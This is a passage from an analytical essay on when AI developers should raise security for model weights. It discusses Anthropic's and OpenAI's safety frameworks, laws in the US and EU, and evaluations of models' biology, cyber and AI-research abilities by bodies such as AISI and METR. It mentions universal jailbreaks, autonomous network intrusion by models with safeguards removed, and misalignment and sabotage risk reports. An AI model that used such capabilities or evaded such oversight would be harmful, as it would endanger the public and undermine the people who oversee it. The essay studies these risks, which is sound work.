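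Biosecurity is therefore the closer precedent, and it also uses fixed classes. The American government keeps a list of "select agents", such as anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register, and the government checks the background of everyone with access. These rules apply because the agent is on the list, and nobody has to show that a particular theft is likely. ABSA International notes that the American manual has a separate section on biosecurity that covers vetting staff, controlling material and protecting computer systems. An AI developer would do better to borrow from these biosecurity rules than from the four containment levels.

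Even the rules for handling pathogens rely on properties that a computer file does not have. Someone who steals a vial needs the skill and equipment to keep the agent alive and grow more of it, and a careful inventory may reveal the theft. A thief can copy a weight file perfectly and leave the original in place. A virus is more dangerous than a file in one respect, because it can spread from person to person without further human effort.

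Perfect copying also limits how far a developer can vary security by task. A laboratory can handle inactivated coronavirus samples at a lower level because they can no longer infect anyone, but a model cannot be inactivated and remain useful. Any complete set of weights gives a thief the whole model, whether the developer uses it for research, serves customers with it or has forgotten it on a backup disk. The model is only as secure as its least protected copy, so a default has to apply to every copy.

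In February 2020, WHO advised laboratories that could not meet its requirements to consider transferring their samples to a national or international reference laboratory that could. AI developers have no shared SL5 site for models that need more security than their owners have, though the small prototypes Nevo proposes could serve in an emergency. Without such a site, a rule requiring SL5 for a class of models would in practice forbid companies from training them until someone has built that protection.

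## Make no fixed commitment and argue each case

Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but for the most dangerous models those safeguards might include security that no company could build alone. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and dropped that promise. It still commits to the protections it already has, but no longer to a higher level of security for more dangerous models. Instead, it publishes an argument about the risk and decides case by case.

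A developer that decides case by case can use everything it knows at the time, including evidence nobody anticipated and what its rivals are doing. But the company that judges whether a delay is necessary would also lose money from it.

### Why Anthropic gave up fixed triggers

When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it said it had expected thresholds to create agreement about danger. Once a model crossed one, the company would add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act. This happened only to a small extent, because models approached the thresholds without clearly crossing them.

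Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that developers have more powerful models by the time the results arrive. Anthropic could act on its own uncertainty, as it did when it activated ASL-3 protections, but uncertainty is a weak argument for asking everyone else to slow down.

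Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet the higher levels by itself. It cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The company could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

Another reason was that a list of controls written years ahead may turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest known version, took effect on 8 July and calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models. Anthropic prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover. A small example of the problem comes from its first year under the old policy, which required tests every three months. Anthropic finished one round three days late because staff were improving their methods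 for drawing out a model's abilities. It later extended the interval to six months after finding that the shorter one favoured frequent tests over thorough ones.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it at length. One argument GovAI reports is that strict triggers can distort risk assessment. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold forces the company to pause, everyone involved has a reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. A company may be more honest about danger if admitting it doesn't mean stopping work.

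### The argument from competition

Anthropic's main justification is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to add protection while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

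In the earlier example, the break-even probability of danger was 5%. If a thief who failed to steal the model had a 60% chance of getting an equally dangerous one from a less secure rival, the security would prevent only 40% as much harm, and the break-even probability would rise to 5% / 0.4, or 12.5%.

Each rival can make the same calculation about Anthropic. If they all do, every leading model may stay poorly protected, even though each company would adopt strong security if the others did too. The argument therefore gives a company a reason to seek a common rule. It is a weaker excuse for low security when that company has the most capable model, because a thief couldn't steal an equally capable one elsewhere.

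### What Anthropic promises, and what it recommends

Anthropic's current policy separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks would keep the risk low if every leading developer took them.

| What AI systems can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make a strong case that neither use nor theft of the model will make catastrophe significantly more likely; guard against opportunistic theft |
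| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use | Security probably near SL4 |
| Carry out sabotage in settings where people rely heavily on them | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, and on monitoring | Make a strong case that the models will not commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
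| Automate AI research or dramatically speed it up | Complete ambitious security research projects; log all critical development work and have AI check the logs | Security probably near SL4, and protection against insiders, including the chief executive |

The gap is widest in the second row, which covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. Anthropic thinks a model that could help develop them probably needs protection against standard operations by state-backed groups, but it commits only to ASL-3, which doesn't cover attacks by states that target the company specifically. GovAI points out that the old policy presented some of these recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments.

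The recommended security level also depends on who has accepted common rules. Anthropic would base its security level on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers or states inside such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights, so a good agreement could reduce the security each of them needs.

Above ASL-3, Anthropic has kept capability thresholds but made them much weaker triggers for security. This resembles WHO's approach to laboratories but lacks WHO's precautionary default, because Anthropic has not promised to apply SL4 when it can't tell whether a model needs it.

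### Published arguments in place of triggers

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe how its models could cause catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities and the protections in place. It must also estimate the remaining risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from rivals' models. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board.

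Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of such an argument. It uses eight claims to assess whether misaligned models might do lasting harm in high-stakes settings, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Anthropic admits that some supporting claims are only "somewhat likely". Critics can dispute a particular step in the argument, which is harder to do when a developer says only that a model passed its tests. But Anthropic has not specified how confident it must be in each claim to continue without stronger protection.

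The reports are also poorly timed for preventing theft. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The weights already exist by then and could be stolen before the analysis appears. An honest report that they are poorly protected is useful to the public but doesn't prevent theft.

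Anthropic must seek outside review only if a report both covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated-research threshold, and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. GovAI nevertheless concluded that the company would mostly be "grading its own homework", because it chooses its goals, judges its progress and decides what to leave out of the public reports.

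The goals appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and are not binding, but Anthropic hopes that announcing them will push staff to meet them. This seems to have worked in one case described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. In February 2026 the company set a deadline of January 2027 to become better at finding ways around its own biological and chemical safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It met the goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties that had run from April to September.

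Anthropic also had a less demanding security goal, which was to launch "moonshot" research into unusually strong security. It had done so by early April. Launching a project is much easier than using its results to protect a model, and Anthropic then replaced the goal with more detailed ones for the projects. It says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it cannot meet them. If it misses one, it has to say so, but it doesn't have to stop training.

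Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI at first disliked the rewrite, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause. They came to see it more favourably because they doubted Anthropic would ever have kept that promise and preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They still thought Anthropic could have made more binding commitments without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability.

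### Commitments that depend on rivals

Anthropic has kept a conditional promise to delay. It applies in two situations, both involving highly capable models.

One is that Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The other is that Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon, can make the same case. It must then match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it does.

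This leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. If there are five relevant competitors, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence of good safety from each, it has only a 33% chance of getting that evidence from all five. One company that reveals nothing is enough to keep the promise from applying. Amodei has said that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that the promise based on a clear lead will seldom apply either.

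Anthropic makes a weaker commitment about individual protections. If a competitor adopts a significantly better one that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. This could spread cheap improvements through the industry, but it is unlikely to produce SL4, because someone has to be the first to pay the high cost of building it.

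GovAI's history of the policy shows that Anthropic's old promise also had an exception. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic loosen them if any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic used to start from strong protections that it could lower if rivals did not match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

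OpenAI still uses the older arrangement. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI has plenty of discretion because it makes all of these judgements itself, but it still needs a reason to depart from its rule, unlike Anthropic, which stays at ASL-3 unless it finds a reason to go further.

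In its handling of Astra, OpenAI interrupted important work partly to follow its own framework, which is evidence that competition doesn't make every binding trigger unrealistic. But the interruption lasted only weeks, and nobody has tested whether a company would keep such a rule if it meant stopping for a year.

### Whether the triggers gave way as they came near

Anthropic explained each major change to its triggers, but a sceptic can point out how often a requirement became weaker shortly before it would have taken effect.

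| Change | Anthropic's reason | A sceptic's reading |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024: a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently no longer triggers ASL-3, only more tests and faster preparation | The threshold was provisional, and abilities at that level did not need ASL-3 | Anthropic removed an automatic trigger before any model set it off |
| March 2025: Anthropic drops its promise to define tests for the next level by the time it develops models at the current one | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels; it will review every threshold whenever it upgrades its safeguards | The promise ended two months before the first model under ASL-3 |
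| May 2025: ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger comes from many people using an unguarded one | The standard became easier to meet about a week before it took effect |
| February 2026: Anthropic drops the promise to pause and makes SL4 a recommendation | One company cannot solve a problem that depends on all of them | The costliest requirements went before any model had triggered them |

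Anthropic's reason for excluding insiders is the least convincing. It argued that a biological catastrophe would probably require many people to have access to a model without safeguards. It also argued that a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, was more likely than a theft to give them that access. But an insider who posts the weights online also gives everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic can't reverse a leak the way it can fix a jailbreak. The argument holds only if such a leak is very unlikely.

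Anthropic's change to its self-copying threshold is easier to defend. It chose the threshold while it was still working out which abilities were dangerous, and it kept self-copying as a reason to test more and prepare faster. Developers will be reluctant to set triggers if they can never withdraw badly chosen ones.

Timing alone cannot settle the dispute. A company learns most about a rule when it has to apply it, so even an honest company would revise its rules as they were about to take effect. But if learning fully explained the revisions, some should have made the approaching requirements stricter. At least one did, when Anthropic took on the burden of proof in October 2024. In March 2025 it also added a threshold for models that could help moderately well-funded state weapons programmes, though no model was then close enough to make that burdensome.

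The February 2026 rewrite looks worse on this test. It removed a threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work and kept only a higher one, two weeks after Anthropic had admitted growing doubt about whether its models had crossed the lower one. Crossing that lower threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on sabotage by its models, but it no longer had to meet that standard.

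Anthropic's decision about the higher threshold supports Karnofsky's argument about honesty. In November 2026 the company decided, based on the progress it expected, that it had met that threshold. Zinner notes that a day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged with some uncertainty that the model had not met it. The company could easily have used that uncertainty as a reason to say nothing. However, the decision did not require SL4 or a pause under the new policy, so the admission was much less burdensome than it would have been before.

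Three weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model to improve security. The delay, which no rule required, is the best evidence so far that a developer can slow down without a fixed trigger. Commenting on the announcement in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that at other times it doesn't. An outsider who has to rely on the company's judgement cannot tell in advance whether it will do the right thing.

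### What the law requires now

If competition prevents companies from protecting their models adequately, the obvious remedy is a law that binds all of them. Anthropic writes that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. In early 2026, GovAI criticised the company for doing less to promote such rules than its own reasoning required.

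The EU has the most specific security rules in force, although its voluntary code lets each company choose its own security goal above a minimum close to SL3. Signatories must report a serious security breach, including theft of model weights, within five days. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the AI Act's rules on the most capable models.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering, but the law does not specify how strong that protection must be. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.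 It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

SB 53 thus makes a voluntary trigger legally binding for as long as the company keeps it in its framework. The effect may be limited for Anthropic, which covers its legal obligations in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and can rewrite its *Responsible Scaling Policy* independently. The law also does little to reveal thefts, because a developer has to report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, and by then the state can no longer respond early.

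New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Lawmakers agreed to bring it close to California's law, so it also relies on published safety frameworks. But it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. Neither law requires a particular security level once a model becomes dangerous, so a company could argue each case as long as it publishes its approach and follows it.

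### Proposals to bind every developer

Anthropic has since proposed stronger rules. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) describes a draft bill from October that would let the government block a model's release if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. This trigger is clear, but it comes late for preventing theft, because the developer already holds the weights and they can be stolen even if the model is never released.

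*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued in September that developers should improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. In the November essay that announced the pretraining delay, Amodei outlined legislation based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the most advanced development. Speed limits and pacing could address theft more directly than a power over releases, because they apply while a model is still in development. For instance, a law could allow training only when the necessary safeguards are in place. Every developer would then face the same delay, and a careful company would lose less by waiting.

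These remain proposals, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that states have led AI regulation in the United States so far. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that liability is enough on its own. Liability would be especially weak against theft, because a victim would have to trace the harm to a stolen model and then show that the developer had been careless with it.

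A national law also does not bind foreign competitors. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A national rule still has some value against theft without China's cooperation, because strong security at American companies makes it harder for China to obtain their models.

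Lawmakers would still have to decide when to require SL4. If they required it only after tests had shown a dangerous ability, every company would get the same late warning. If they required it whenever a developer could not rule out danger, someone other than the developer would have to judge the evidence. They would also have to give companies time to prepare, since requiring SL4 at once would stop every company that had not already started building it.

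## Can tests show in time that a threshold has been crossed?

If lawmakers tied SL4 to test results, they would be relying on the tests to warn developers early enough to finish the extra security, whether that takes weeks or years. Any developer that waits for proof of danger relies on the same thing. Recent tests in biology, cyber attacks and AI research have differed widely in how much notice they gave.

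### Novices at the laboratory bench

Two studies from February 2026 help to explain why Anthropic could not tell from its quick biology tests how high the risk was.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on biology tasks done entirely on a computer. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On a virology test, the average score was 0.277 with a model and 0.051 without. With a model's help, novices often matched or beat human experts.

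Making a virus also takes physical work. Anthropic had supported a wet-lab trial, in which people carried out real experiments, but did not name it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) is one published trial that fits the description. It followed 153 novices through the steps for recovering a virus from its genetic material, of whom 77 could use language models from mid-2025 and 76 had only the internet. To succeed on the main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, a participant had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus.

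Four of the 77 people with a model succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without one (6.6%). The success rate with a model was 0.79 times the rate without one, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. With so few successes, a trial of this size had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true doubling of the success rate.

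People with a model did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Among the 128 people who stayed to the end, 80% of those with a model succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without. That difference was significant, but the researchers made several comparisons, and one could easily look significant by chance.

A developer that waits for proof of danger would not raise security based on these results. A developer following the cannot-rule-out rule would raise it, because the upper end of the interval allows for a large effect. More data of the same kind could narrow the interval, but only for models that developers have since replaced.

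The tested models were already more than half a year old when the results appeared. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, came out in November 2026, about 16 months after the models were current. It examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments. Newer models gave more accurate advice.

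This weakens a common explanation, that novices in the trial failed because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn only by doing. If bad advice was part of the problem, better models may fix that part. But better advice might not lead to more successful experiments, and only another trial can show whether it does.

### Britain's test networks

Cyber tests are faster and more direct. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks called ranges and lets models attack them without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack.

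In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did too. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error.

The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. It had weak defences and a planted way in, and nobody was watching for intruders. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could exploit poorly secured systems, and planned to test models on better-defended networks.

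One of these, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy followed many of the usual recommendations for defending a network and had no planted way in. AISI published the results on 1 December.

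| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These results are unlikely to be luck. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. Both successful models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and repaired or built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

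The test conditions favoured the models in some ways. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI said it had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect what ordinary customers can do. There were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But testing without safeguards is appropriate for judging the risk from theft, because a thief can remove them from a stolen copy.

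The low cost also affects how much security a developer needs. RAND assumes an amateur has a budget of $1,000. At $168 a run, that would pay for five attempts on a network like Zero Energy if the amateur had a copy of the model without safeguards, though live defenders might stop all five.

### How much notice the cyber tests gave

Mythos Preview succeeded in April, about four months before OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. A developer that took the April result as a warning had time to restrict access to its weights and limit outgoing data. It did not have time to activate SL5, even if it had already done the years of preparation required, because the SL5 Task Force allows six months for activation alone.

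AISI published the results of its harder test almost three months after OpenAI released Astra, too late to warn anyone about the model. The results supported OpenAI's Critical rating but could not have prompted the extra security. AISI needed longer to build Zero Energy than the four months between the April result and OpenAI's announcement. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

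A pass-or-fail test can also hide progress. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy completely, and nobody could have told from that result that its successor would solve it in every finished run. Partial scores are more informative. For The Last Ones, AISI also reports how many of the 32 steps each model completes.

Even partial scores can be hard to extrapolate. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks down the two models' success rates by difficulty.

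| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels were a poor guide to how difficult a challenge was for the model. A forecaster with only its scores could not have predicted that the success rate would more than quadruple on the easy challenges but only double on the medium ones. The elite challenges still leave room to measure later models, but because both models scored zero on them, they give little indication of how close a model is to solving one.

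### What doubled progress means

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is different because it can depend on the company's rate of progress as well as on what one model can do. Zinner describes two ways the threshold can be met. Anthropic could have a model able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would normally see in two.

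Anthropic defines normal progress by considering how fast it would expect to improve without much help from AI, and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling due only to extra staff or chips would not count. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still faster progress if it continues.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the overall rate takes much more than doubling each researcher's output. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted evidence.

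In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year's 9× gain combines 3× more computing power with 3× better methods, and doubling the rate of progress raises the yearly gain to 81×. If computing power still grows only 3×, methods have to improve 27×, which is three years' normal progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one year. Cotra estimates that progress in methods would have to speed up about 2.5 to 3 times, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the overall acceleration.

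Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so that

rate of progress in methods ∝ √(labour × experimental computing).

If computing power for experiments does not increase, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra thinks the true figure may now be about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. These figures roughly agree, but they rest on a very simple model and on people's impressions of their own productivity.

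Under the same model, researchers' productivity could give an early warning. A fourfold gain in labour would double the rate of progress in methods, but with computing power still growing 3× a year, overall progress would be only 1.5 times as fast as normal. A developer that measured productivity well could therefore see large gains before its overall rate of progress had doubled.

It is difficult to measure well whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report that argued that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, and asked Anthropic to report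 other indicators that would show progress sooner.

### The threshold in the autumn of 2026

By August 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of its best task-based tests for automated research, so the tests could no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence.

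The company's public estimates then changed quickly. The table includes the papers it filed for selling shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Position on the acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public Risk Report | Less than a factor of 2 |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times |
| 26 October | Share filing | Anthropic might not recognise an acceleration until after it had happened |
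| 2 November | Amended filing | This had already happened once; Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About twice the earlier rate |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, with some uncertainty |
| 10 November | Second amended filing | Anthropic has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

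METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks, which they spent examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen people. METR used an index of scores on many tests to compare how fast Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 with how fast they improved from March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated that the newer rate was 1.9 times the older one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

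Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have been improving faster before October 2025 than its scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

These figures would not trigger the threshold for a developer that required proof of a doubling, because the best estimate is just under 2 and the interval extends well below that. They would easily trigger it under the cannot-rule-out rule.

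Anthropic could act before the measurements were conclusive because its policy lets it rely on expectations. The system card for Mythos 5.2 covered one model, while the filing covered the company's progress across successive models, including unfinished ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress up to the newest model is 1.9 times the normal rate, and that staff expect the next two models to raise it to 2.3 times. Anthropic could then correctly write that the newest model had not met the threshold and, a day later, that the company had met it.

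Relying on forecasts makes sense when the evidence comes late. By the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a score. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

Forecasters have also underestimated this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This is partly because outsiders mostly see released models. Mowshowitz thinks the view that Mythos was a single jump in otherwise steady progress could fit the public models alone, but not the full set that includes unreleased ones.

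### Whether the threshold had already passed in July

METR also examined whether Anthropic should have recognised the acceleration earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning.

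The private version of Anthropic's August report was less definite than the public one. In a passage from it quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought the public version had understated the acceleration.

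The evidence for a crossing in July is weak, however. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not happened by then. Cotra judged in November that it had happened, but that judgment took into account several more months of progress.

If the threshold was crossed by 15 July, Anthropic's determination came almost four months late. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters only because the policy attaches duties to the threshold, so a small disagreement about measurement can delay them. Anthropic could have treated 1.97 as close enough. A safety buffer that started these duties at, say, 1.5 would have avoided most of the dispute.

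### What outside evaluators add

METR gave the public information that Anthropic had not. Readers of the public August report knew that Anthropic put the acceleration below 2, but could not tell how close to 2 it was. METR had seen both versions of the report and could describe the difference. AISI contributed a new network that OpenAI had not built, which made it harder to attribute the models' success to a test that happened to suit them.

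Outside evaluators still depend on what a company lets them see and publish. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, and during the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in training methods, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR was allowed to say that material had been redacted and to describe it in general terms, so readers can see how much of the argument they have to take on trust.

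Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of how it speeds up research could help a competitor do the same. But Anthropic redacted the evidence that would show whether AI is causing the acceleration and how long it may continue. The public has the index of test scores, which is the evidence most likely to lag behind events.

Redactions tend to matter more as evaluators get better access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had relied only on the company's internal report. METR's later team saw much more but could publish only a small part of what it saw.

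METR has tried to protect its independence in other ways. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it used free access to the company's models. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and METR disclosed this and had the person's work reviewed by a colleague without that conflict. METR also criticised redactions, while acknowledging that doing so could affect its future access to companies.

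### Which tests could trigger security in time

Cyber tests come closest to giving a developer usable warning. They take hours or days, and evaluators can repeat them cheaply on each new version of a model. Their main weakness is that models now solve them faster than evaluators can build new ones. AISI would need to have the next cyber range ready before models solve the current one, and to include active defenders so that the results are more realistic. Developers would also need to submit models still in training, so that the results could affect how well they protect the finished weights.

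In biology, the warning came early but has never become definite. Anthropic had reason for concern by early 2025, so a developer willing to act on doubt has had well over a year to improve its security, while one that wanted proof would still be waiting. The most useful new evidence would come from a larger wet-lab trial with current models. Researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as in the published trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from a success rate of 6.6%. They could recruit continuously and give newer participants the newest models, so that the results were not always out of date. They would also have to decide beforehand how large an effect would count as dangerous, to avoid repeating the same argument over the next result.

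For AI research, test scores alone probably cannot give enough notice. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Controlled experiments could help. A company could randomly assign comparable research tasks to teams with and without its newest model and measure how long each team takes. This would avoid relying on staff's impressions, though short tasks may not represent a whole research project.

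Anthropic could make its forecasts easier to judge by giving them to an evaluator before training each model. The evaluator could keep them secret and later publish how accurate they were. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's conclusions without making the data public. Both steps would help outsiders decide whether to trust a trigger based on models that do not exist yet, and neither would reveal how to speed up research.

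## What early and late containment cost in biology

Even with good tests, a developer will sometimes raise security for a harmless model or leave a dangerous one poorly secured. AI companies have only a few years' experience with the consequences of these mistakes, while biologists have more than half a century. Biologists have put safe experiments behind airlocks, and pathogens have escaped from their laboratories and killed people.

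### The recombinant DNA pause

The usual example of over-reaction in biology is the response to recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. By 1974 they had put genes from toads and fruit flies into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that copies the foreign DNA as it multiplies. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* suggests that biologists understood *E. coli* better than any other species. But some strains live in the human gut, where they can exchange genes with bacteria that cause disease.

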